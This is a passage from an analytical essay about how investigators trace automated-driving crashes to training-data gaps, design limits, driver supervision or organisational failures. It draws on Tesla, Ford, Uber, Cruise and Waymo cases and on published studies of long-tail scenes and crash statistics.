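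The most useful logs list what the software detected and how it classified each object. Uber's log showed the label for Elaine Herzberg switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so investigators could trace the car's wrong predictions. But even with that log, they could not tell how many examples of people pushing bicycles Uber had used to train the classifier.

Video shows what a person could have seen, which may differ from the input the software received. At Williston, the recovered pictures did not show the crash. The Ford in Philadelphia saved one picture a second, each 160 pixels wide. If the camera's view was 50 degrees wide, the stopped Elantra was about 11 pixels across in the picture taken from 100 feet away. A person can recognise a car at that size, but investigators cannot use the saved picture to work out what the detector output for the original, which was presumably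 much sharper.

### Recreating the crash

On a test track, investigators can change one thing at a time. If a car fails to brake for a white trailer, they can try a dark one, then a cloudy day. If it fails every time, colour and light are probably not the main cause. NHTSA did roughly this after the Williston crash. In its crossing-path tests, a Tesla and a Mercedes both failed even though there was no trailer or bright sky.

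A failure in a track test doesn't show whether the training data or a hand-written rule caused it. The dummy target can also mislead investigators if the network wasn't trained on similar objects. The test car must also run the same software as the crashed car, which is hard to arrange when the manufacturer updates its cars over the air.

Simulations test whichever parts of the system the engineers include. Volvo assumed perfect sensors when it simulated its braking system in the Uber crash, so its results show how the system would have responded to a pedestrian it had already detected. They can't reveal a gap in the data used to train the detector.

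### Getting answers from the company

The most direct way to learn about a car's training data is to ask the company that has it. In the investigation of 956 Tesla crashes, NHTSA asked manufacturers how they detected emergency scenes and how they developed and validated their systems. Its published summary of those requests does not mention training data.

In its July 2026 letter to Tesla about glare and fog, the agency went further and asked for counts of training examples. Crash investigations have lacked such counts, and Tesla's answer may stay confidential.

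Lawsuits can also produce evidence about development. In the Banner family's case, the engineers testified that Tesla had made no changes for cross traffic, which was more informative than a count of trailer pictures would have been. But a court case covers only what the lawyers ask about, and a settlement can end it before a trial produces more evidence.

Outside consultants may get better access to a company's data, as Exponent did with Cruise, but the company that hires them can decide how much of their findings to make public.

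Former employees are another source. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) cites former Tesla data labellers, who marked up videos from the company's cars and were "sharply critical" of the technology. Labellers can describe which objects they had to mark and which they could skip, but they are less reliable on how often a scene appeared in the data. Someone who labelled 200 clips a day for two years would have seen about 100,000, or 1% of a collection of ten million.

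### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

All these methods depend on someone knowing that the crash happened. Tesla receives crash data over the mobile network if there is a connection and the car's antenna survives. NHTSA found in 2024 that the company largely received data only for crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or the device that lifts the hood to protect pedestrians. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record.

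Airbags deploy in a smaller share of all crashes than of police-recorded crashes, because many crashes are never reported to the police. In the notes to its safety figures, Tesla cites a NHTSA estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If 30 of every 100 police-recorded crashes involve an injury, those 100 represent about 219 actual crashes. Assuming that police hear about every crash with an airbag deployment, airbags deploy in about 8% of all crashes. Crashes on Autopilot may be more severe than average because many happen at highway speed, so Tesla probably receives data on a larger share of them.

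Ford's system was less informative. The data its cars sent did not show whether an airbag had deployed. The company learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports under the Standing General Order, while nine other carmakers each filed fewer than ten. The NTSB thinks such crashes are underreported, so the counts may depend more on which companies receive crash data automatically than on whose cars crash most.

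A company may also have the data but be unable to search it reliably. NHTSA (2026) said that the data and labelling gaps Tesla described in the glare investigation could have led to underreporting for parts of the period the agency was studying. The gaps concerned records of crashes with Full Self-Driving engaged, not necessarily the labels on training images. Still, a company that has trouble finding its own crashes in glare may also have trouble counting the scenes with glare in its training footage.

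Some crash reports arrive too late to be of much use. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD*. Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

### Redacted crash reports

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives under the Standing General Order, but a company can ask it to withhold parts as "confidential business information" (Fortune, 2026). For years, Tesla used this provision to withhold the description of what happened in nearly all its crashes.

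In 2026 Tesla lifted some of these redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that the company released all 17 descriptions it had filed for its robotaxis, and that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. Four more unredacted reports followed in July (McDee, 2026, *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*).

The new descriptions show how easily a redacted report could mislead. In January 2026, a Tesla robotaxi hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph while a remote operator was driving, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explains. With the description hidden, the car would seem to have failed to recognise the roadworks. A remote operator had also driven another Tesla robotaxi into a metal fence.

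The change did not apply to Tesla's Level 2 systems. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that driver assistance was engaged in both cars, but that Tesla withheld the same details as in its other Level 2 reports. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there or stopped because the driver was unresponsive, but the public reports don't include enough information to tell which. A year later, Tesla was still redacting its reports on fatal Level 2 crashes, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026).

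Electrek has identified some of the redacted crashes by comparing their times and places with local news stories. This can reveal the circumstances of a crash but not the software version, which is especially useful for studying training. Suppose cars hit 12 stopped vehicles in 100 million miles with one version, and two in the same distance after the company retrained the detector on more stopped vehicles. If the company had changed little else, that would be good evidence that the old training data was inadequate. Outsiders cannot make this comparison without the version numbers.

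### When the log shows nothing

Suppose a car on a motorway at night hits a mattress that has fallen off a truck, and its log shows "no object detected" for the last five seconds. Before looking for a cause, investigators need to know what that entry means. When the Ford in Philadelphia detected no vehicle within 492 feet, its log recorded "No vehicle" but also filled in "Moving" as the vehicle type by default. The log contains six such readings from the last two seconds before the crash. Someone who didn't know about this default could easily conclude that the car was tracking moving traffic.

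If the entry really means that the software reported nothing, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What detailed data from the car might show | Record that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No mattresses in the training data | Very low scores in every frame, while other objects score normally | Count of mattresses in the training set |
| Mattresses present but mislabelled | Similar low scores, or a high score for the wrong label | The labelled images and the instructions to labellers |
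| No label for debris | No debris score at all, perhaps weak scores for other labels | The network's list of labels |
| Detection removed by a threshold | A score below the cut-off, or a discarded radar echo | Unfiltered scores and echoes, with the threshold settings |
| Degraded sensor | Lane lines and other vehicles disappear too | Full-resolution images and the sensor's self-checks |

Investigators can start with the unfiltered scores. If the network has a "debris" label and its scores rise from 0.31 to 0.38 and then 0.44 as the car approaches, a threshold of 0.5 explains the empty log. A threshold of 0.3 would have let the detection through, but might also make the car brake for shadows. The training data may also be part of the explanation, because a network trained on few mattresses is likely to score them low.

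Suppose the scores for debris stay near zero in every frame, while lane lines and other cars score above 0.9. The camera was probably working, and no debris detection was close to the threshold. The network's list of labels would show whether it could have reported debris at all.

Once other causes are ruled out, there are two possible explanations for a network giving a mattress a low score, and the car's data may not be enough to tell which is correct. The training data may have contained no mattresses, or it may have contained hundreds that the labellers left unmarked, which would have trained the network to treat them as part of the road. The company needs more footage if there were no mattresses, but if they were left unmarked, more footage labelled in the same way would make the problem worse.

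Some crashes would not fit this table. The software may have detected the mattress but placed it in the next lane, or the recording may have failed, as it did in San Antonio.

### Re-running the footage

Investigators could narrow down the explanations by running the original footage through the same version of the network, then editing the footage and running it again. For example, they could replace the mattress with a parked car in the same position and light. If the parked car scores 0.95, the footage was good enough for the software to detect an obstacle there, and the problem lies in how the network handles mattresses.

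Testing the car's network on edited footage requires the original footage at full resolution, along with any radar data and earlier frames that the software used. The edited pictures also have to look natural, because a network may respond to a sharp edge around the pasted car. The company would need to keep every version of the network that it releases, but a network with 50 million weights takes up only about 200 megabytes.

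Running a later version, as Uber did with the data from the Tempe crash, shows only whether the changes since then would have helped.

Investigators can learn more by adding the missing scenes and retraining the network with nothing else changed. If 500 well-labelled examples of mattresses raise the score from 0.05 to 0.9, poor coverage becomes a convincing explanation, although mislabelled examples in the old data could produce the same result. Feldman and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they retrained detectors on pictures with added emergency lights, but they also used a filter to remove flare, so the training data was not the only change.

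### Counting the training scenes

A company can count scenes of a particular kind by searching labels only if someone has labelled them. Otherwise, people have to look through the images. If they check 10,000 random images from a collection of ten million and find no mattresses, the share with mattresses could still, statistically, be as high as about 0.03%, or 3,000 images.

Software that searches for similar pictures would be faster, but if it relies on a network that doesn't recognise mattresses, it may miss the images investigators want.

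An accurate count of training images can still mislead, because at 30 frames a second, 3,000 images could all come from 100 seconds of video of one mattress on one road. Investigators would learn more from the number of separate encounters, broken down by lighting, distance and position. The company would also have to disclose how often it used each image in training, because engineers can make a network train on rare scenes more often than on common ones.

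Waymo's filter for difficult scenes shows that a company can sort its driving logs automatically. But a company may train on only part of its logs, so a scene in the logs may be missing from the training data.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

Engineers can also estimate how much a new picture differs from the training data. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its features, and pictures that the network treats as similar have similar lists. Engineers measure the distance from the new picture's list to the nearest lists from the training data. Suppose ordinary road pictures have an average distance of 4, with a standard deviation of 1, and the picture of the mattress has a distance of 9. Its distance is then (9 − 4) / 1 = 5 standard deviations above the average, which suggests that the training data contained few pictures like it.

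A large distance does not show what was unfamiliar. Glare, an unusual bridge or the mattress could each produce the same distance. The measure can also miss an unfamiliar object. A network that has never learned to distinguish a pale mattress from a patch of concrete may give them similar lists, so the distance would be small even though the training data had no mattresses.

False alarms are another problem. If 1% of ordinary pictures score above the chosen limit, a camera taking 36 pictures a second will produce an alarm about every three seconds. Investigators would have to compare the crash with uneventful stretches of the same drive before concluding much from a high score.

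Another method, called membership inference, tests whether a particular picture was in the training data, usually by checking whether the network makes unusually small errors on it. This is of little use after a crash, because the crash footage is new and could not have been in the training data. Investigators want to know whether the training data included similar scenes, and to test for those they would first need copies of pictures that might show them.

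A car could calculate the distance score as it drives and save it with the crash data. At four bytes a score and 36 scores a second, the last 20 seconds would take up less than three kilobytes. Investigators would then know whether the scene had looked unfamiliar to the network before the crash, even if the car saved no pictures.

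## Were these scenes really rare?

Outsiders seldom learn what data a company used to train its software, but they can judge roughly how often a scene occurs in ordinary traffic. They can also use manuals, design decisions and earlier crashes to tell whether a weakness was already known. The table gives the results of four tests for each of nine cases. "Unknown" means the public record doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

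| Case | Rare in ordinary traffic? | Evidence that it was rare in the developer's data? | Weakness known beforehand? | Would more data alone have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, 2016 | No | Yes: training images showed the rears of vehicles | Yes | No |
| Tesla, later truck crashes, 2019–2023 | Crossing trucks: no. Overturned trucks: yes | Unknown | Crossing: yes. Overturned: unknown | Delray Beach: no. Others: unknown |
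| Tesla, stopped emergency vehicles, 2018–2022 | No, for a large fleet | Unknown | Yes | Doubtful |
| Ford BlueCruise, stopped cars, 2024 | No | Unknown | Yes | Cruise control: no. AEB: unknown |
| Tesla FSD in glare, fog and dust, from 2023 | No | Unknown | Yes, in general terms | Only in part |
| Xiaomi SU7, work zone, 2025 | No | Unknown | In part: AEB ignored cones and water-filled barriers | Unknown |
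| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Crossing at night: no. Pushing a bicycle: perhaps | Unknown | Foreseeable, according to the NTSB | Possibly |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Waymo, 2023–2026 | Towed pickup: yes. School buses: no | Unknown | Pickup: unknown. Buses: yes, after the first passes | Pickup: possibly. Buses: not for the priority error |

Three of these scenes were plainly rare: a truck lying on its side, a pickup towed backwards at an angle, and a pedestrian thrown in front of a robotaxi. Drivers regularly see or hear about most of the others. Williston is the only case with direct evidence about training data, and the gap in that data was deliberate.

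These are some of the best-documented cases, and investigators examined several of them because people died. We therefore can't use the table's proportions to estimate what share of all automated-driving crashes involve rare scenes.

### The argument that the long tail is the main obstacle

Developers often describe rare scenes as the hardest remaining part of the work. When Nvidia unveiled Alpamayo, a set of AI models meant to help cars reason about what they see, Musk predicted that the company would easily reach 99% but then find it "super hard to solve the long tail of the distribution", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia’s Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There*.

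The safety engineer Koopman has made the fullest argument for this view. It starts with how far a car must be driven to prove that it is safe. In his slides *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) assumes a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. Checking that a car meets this target would take three to ten times that distance, or up to a billion miles, which he says is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Even that much driving would miss nearly all the surprises in his imagined world with 100,000 kinds of them.

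In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares training data to a sample of a million lottery tickets. The odds of winning the Powerball jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample has a 0.3% chance of containing a jackpot. Someone who learned about the lottery from those tickets would probably conclude there was no jackpot. Severe crashes are similar in that they are very rare per mile but matter more than anything else in the data.

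Koopman adds that ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. Fifty elements can form 19,600 different groups of three. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A training set can contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without enough examples to teach this difference.

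He also points out that robotaxi companies employ remote assistants for scenes the software can't handle, and takes this as an admission that the companies can't train it for everything. This is a good argument, because remote staff cost money and a company that could do without them presumably would.

It is still uncertain how heavy the tail is. In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) offers some support for a heavy tail. It reports that a power law fits the variation in how people and automated cars drive, including rare and dangerous deviations. With a bell curve, a deviation of six standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one of three, whereas with a power law whose exponent is 3, doubling a deviation makes it only eight times rarer. But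 these data describe driving behaviour, not how many kinds of odd scene exist, which is what Koopman's argument depends on.

### Why rare scenes may need so much data

Mobileye, which supplied the camera chip in the Williston Tesla, has published a mathematical version of the long-tail argument. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) consider a simple neural network that learns from one common type of scene and many rare ones. The common scene has two equally good answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, but each training example records only one.

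Training on the common scene therefore pushes the network back and forth. The pushes cancel out on average but leave a random drift. After T training steps, the drift in any one direction is about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. A rare scene with probability p turns up about pT times, and each time it pushes the network the right way. The ratio of useful signal to noise is

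pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The network learns the rare scene reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1. That takes roughly 1/(dp²) steps, so a scene ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training.

The amount of training needed to reduce the overall error depends on how heavy the tail is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that for a moderately heavy tail, it grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the combined probability of the scenes the network has yet to learn, so halving ε takes 16 times as much training. For a heavier tail, it grows as 1/ε¹⁰, and halving ε takes 1,024 times as much.

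The calculation assumes that each scene appears in the training data at its natural frequency, but engineers can include rare scenes more often. Raising a scene's share of the training examples from one in a million to one in a thousand would, by the same formula, cut the required training by a factor of a million. This works only for scenes that the company has already found and labelled correctly. The calculation also models a network with only one hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture but don't prove that larger networks would do worse, and their company, Mobileye, sells a rival approach.

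### The argument that these were known limits

The NTSB's and NHTSA's findings suggest that many of the crashes resulted from the systems' design limits rather than from rare scenes. The Teslas that crashed at Williston and Delray Beach were not designed to detect crossing trucks. Ford chose the speed above which its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles. NHTSA described the glare, fog and dust in its Full Self-Driving investigation as "common roadway conditions". An engineer could easily have described each of these scenes before the crash, and the owner's manual described some of them.

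IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists other crashes with ordinary objects and blames them on faulty software. A driverless Pony.ai car hit a sign in 2021, a TuSimple truck hit a concrete barrier in 2022, and a Cruise car ran into the back of a bus in 2023. Signs, barriers and buses are not rare, though any of these scenes may have had an unusual detail.

Koopman could reply that they were still edge cases. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road, and says that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment fault has met one "by definition". He is right to separate frequency on the road from frequency in the data. But if every mistake counts as an edge case, no crash could be evidence against the long-tail explanation. The definition also suggests the wrong repair for Ford's cruise control,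 which needed a different rule for responding to stationary cars when travelling at high speed.

Still, rare scenes can be the reason a system has a known limit. Ford's 65 mph cut-off was meant to keep its cars from braking for signs and bridges. Among the many bridges, signs and shadows on the road, a few will look like a stopped car to the sensors. If Ford's software could have reliably told these from real stopped cars, the company would not have needed the cut-off. The stopped Honda in San Antonio was an ordinary sight, but unusual bridges and signs may help explain why the Ford was designed to ignore it.

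### The argument that supervision failed

The driver is supposed to catch whatever a Level 2 system misses. On this view, whether the driver was watching matters far more than how rare the scene was. NHTSA took this position when it closed its Autopilot investigation. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, made a similar point about BlueCruise in an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. She said that letting people take their hands off the wheel means "they will likely take their minds off the driving task".

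Koopman also drew this lesson from the Tempe crash, so one person can hold both views. In his 2018 slides, he wrote that pedestrians in the road are to be expected, that immature software will fail, and that a lone operator will sometimes stop paying attention. A company testing on public roads therefore has to show that the operator is alert, has time to respond, and can take over successfully. If each of these conditions held independently 95% of the time, all three would hold only 86% of the time.

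Supervision has the great advantage of not requiring anyone to predict the next odd scene, but it has limits even with a conscientious driver. The Xiaomi driver took over after about a second and still hit the barrier. The driver at Rimrock said the low sun was in his eyes and he saw the stopped cars too late. The Cruise car had no driver. When a Waymo car asked a remote agent about a school bus, the agent gave the wrong answer.

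### The argument that organisations failed

The NTSB traced the Tempe crash to Uber's inadequate safety culture. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told any company testing automated cars on public roads that "this crash -- it was about you", as quoted in the blog post *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*.

As an IEEE Spectrum article explains, automation moves human error from the end of a chain of events, where a driver makes a mistake, to the beginning, where a programmer does. Such errors can stay hidden for years. The article predicts that without adequate regulation and clear standards, companies will cut corners.

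Safety standards have a related weakness. Koopman and Widen write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the industry's standards focus on hazards engineers have specifically identified, and still carry assumptions from when a human supervised the car. Without a driver, a company also has to deal with hazards its engineers have not identified.

The organisational view best explains why some weaknesses lasted so long. Tesla's engineers testified that the company made no changes for cross traffic in the three years after Williston, and a shortage of footage doesn't explain that. But a manager might have done something to prevent almost any crash, so the argument is convincing only when a specific decision looked wrong on the information available at the time. Uber made such a decision when it removed the second operator while rarely checking the videos, but nothing published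 about Waymo's first collision with the towed pickup reveals one.

Most crashes have several causes, and the four explanations often apply together. *A comprehensive accident investigation system for assisted driving vehicles* sorts the causes of three Chinese crashes into groups such as driver, assistance system and road. In one crash, the system warned of an obstacle, but the driver reacted late, then steered right while accidentally pressing the accelerator. The study also lists a risk from how the system was controlling the car.

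### What thousands of crashes can add

Larger sets of crashes might show whether automated cars have particular trouble with unusual scenes. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) uses data on 2,100 crashes of Level 2 and Level 4 cars and about 35,100 crashes of human-driven cars. It matches each of 548 Californian crashes of Level 4 cars with five crashes of human-driven cars at or near the same place, on the same day of the week and at a similar time.

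The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the Level 4 cars, and the odds that the car was turning were about twice as high. The odds that it was raining were a third as high.

Both groups in Abdel-Aty and Ding's study consist entirely of crashes, so the results show differences in the kinds of crashes each group had, although the paper describes them as differences in the risk of an accident. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 1,000 crashes, 50 of them at dusk, and robotaxis have 100, ten of them at dusk. Dusk accounts for 5% of the human drivers' crashes and 10% of the robotaxis', so the odds that a crash happened at dusk are about twice as high for the robotaxis, even though they had 80% fewer crashes at dusk.

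The dawn and dusk result is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 10.8, and the difference reverses in the full data, where 3.5% of automated cars' crashes and 4.9% of human drivers' crashes happened at dawn or dusk.

A less prominent result concerns scenes more like those in the table. About 5% of the automated cars' crashes happened where an earlier incident or a work zone had disrupted traffic, compared with 1.3% of human drivers' crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that the figure was 7.48% higher for Level 2 cars than for Level 4 cars. If they mean percentage points, as they seem to, the shares were roughly 9% for Level 2 and 1.4% for Level 4. Nearly all of the excess over human drivers would then come from driver assistance, which people use mostly on highways, rather than robotaxis.

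Newer federal reports show a different pattern for turning crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) collected data on 2,450 crashes of automated cars and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind.

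The two turning results may be compatible. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted any crash in which the automated car was turning, which could include crashes where it hesitated and was hit from behind. Jang separated out collisions in which one vehicle cut across another's path. Jang did not try to reconcile the studies case by case.

Jang's results have weaknesses too. A language model classified each crash from the operating company's written description, and it agreed with the structured federal data on the type of crash only 74% of the time. Correcting for its errors makes the single-vehicle result stronger, but the turning result can't be checked directly against the federal data. The descriptions also leave things out. In at least 46% of the crashes where the federal form named a police agency, the company's description didn't mention the police.

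Neither study can show much about how rare these scenes were, because standard crash types are too broad. The "rear-end" type, for example, includes both the Tesla that hit a fire engine in Culver City and a car that bumps another at a traffic light.

### Crash files do not show how common a scene is

Crash records are a biased sample of road scenes because they omit the scenes that a system handled well. A scene's share of the crashes depends on both how often cars encounter it and how dangerous it is.

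If emergency scenes and work zones account for 0.1% of a fleet's miles and 5% of its crashes, each of those miles is about 53 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. If they account for 1% of the miles and the same 5% of crashes, each mile is only about five times as dangerous. The crash records would be the same in both cases, even though the scenes are ten times as common in the second.

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to using NHTSA's Standing General Order reports to compare systems. They argue that the reports are useful for spotting failures, but that a fleet driving further or in harder places has more opportunities to crash. Measuring risk requires knowing the distance driven, and measuring it for one kind of scene requires knowing how many times the cars met that scene. No public source has that number for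 parked fire engines or crossing trailers.

Teslas on Autopilot or cruise control crashed into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles 16 times in four years, so they met such vehicles at least 16 times. It's impossible to tell from crash files whether they safely passed another thousand or another million.

The same bias makes it hard to infer from crashes that a scene is rare. If a fleet has had only one crash with a towed pickup, it may have encountered no other towed pickups, or it may have handled all the others correctly.

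### Common on the road but scarce in the data

A scene can be familiar to drivers and still be scarce in the training data. Koopman reports that an early perception system his team tested had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently contained no rain or construction zones, where people often wear such clothing. A company that keeps its test cars away from roadworks for safety would create the same gap. At Williston the cause was labelling, because the sides of trailers didn't count as targets.

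Automatic selection can create gaps too, as Waymo's long-tail dataset illustrates. Waymo wrote rules to find difficult scenes in its driving logs, with categories such as construction, pedestrians, debris and special vehicles. The rules cover a range of scenes, including emergency vehicles blocking the road, closures that change the car's route, flooded roads and pedestrians who are hard to see. So a parked fire engine like the one at Culver City counts as a long-tail scene under Waymo's definition.

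But Xu and colleagues explain that these rules rely on labels that Waymo's software generates automatically, including detections, tracks and predictions. If the software labels a fire engine as an ordinary truck, a rule that looks for emergency vehicles may miss it. Waymo also picks some scenes by hand and uses Gemini, Google's language model, to search for particular objects, which should recover some of what the rules miss. The rules are still least reliable for scenes that the software perceives poorly. No investigation has shown that this contributed to any of the nine cases.

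Whether the scenes in the dataset count as rare also depends on what "rare" means. Waymo classed 0.03% of miles as difficult, which is three miles a year for someone who drives 10,000. Such scenes would make up a very small share of the training data but still be familiar to any experienced driver.

As a second measure of rarity, the researchers had Gemini, a language model, score video clips from several datasets between 0 and 100 for how complex, risky and unusual they looked. Waymo's dataset scored well above the others overall, and its top tenth of clips averaged about 93. These scores don't measure how often such scenes occur.

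### How driving models score on rare scenes

To score a model on these clips, Waymo's raters first gave grades from 0 to 10 to three possible paths for the car over the next five seconds. A path needed at least a 6 to count as safe and feasible. The model proposes its own path and receives the grade of the rated path closest to its own. The score falls as the model's path departs from the rated ones, but never below 4.

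A baseline model scored 7.14. Fine-tuning it on Waymo's long-tail clips raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and having the model generate several answers at run time raised it to 7.39. The training clips contributed 0.08 points, the same as the extra cameras. There were only 2,037 clips, so a larger collection might help more, but this result doesn't support the idea that a modest number of rare examples solves the problem.

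Poutine scored 7.99, the highest of the outside entries that Xu and colleagues describe. Its developers had trained it partly by rewarding it for a high score on this same measure. Two other entries that started from the same family of language models, Qwen2.5, scored 7.56 and 7.74. A much lighter system without a language model scored 7.54. The training method therefore made about as much difference as the choice between a small network and a large language model.

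An average near 8 can hide serious failures. A model that scored 8.4 on 90% of the clips and the minimum of 4 on the rest would average about 8. The test also compares planned paths with the raters' choices but doesn't let the model drive, so nobody can calculate from its scores how often the model would crash.

### Have bigger models and fleets settled the question?

The best evidence that they have comes from Waymo's overall record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. It reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. This is stronger evidence than Waymo's own comparisons because the company did not produce it. The result varied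 by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Eric Teoh, who led the study, as saying that Waymo's cars have lower crash rates "in the areas they operate". For crashes overall, this is strong evidence that rare scenes do not keep robotaxis from being safer than people.

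The study is much weaker evidence about any particular rare scene than about average safety. Its driverless miles included only 64 police-reportable crashes. If one kind of scene caused a crash every 100 million miles on average, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such crash in 50 million miles. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous weakness that goes unnoticed.

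Other results from 2026 show that weaknesses can also persist after a company has noticed them. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, and drove into closed freeway lanes again after an update for construction zones. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article about the Austin school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that end-to-end networks are hard to correct once they have learned an unwanted behavior. He may be right, but Waymo traced some of the passes to a mistaken priority in its software, and later said it had received no citations since March.

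A larger fleet finds rare scenes sooner, but it also encounters more scenes that it can't yet handle. If its mileage grows tenfold while its failure rate per mile falls by half, it will have five times as many failures.

Fleet size does even less for a known limit such as Ford's, since ten times as many Mustangs would have followed the same rule.
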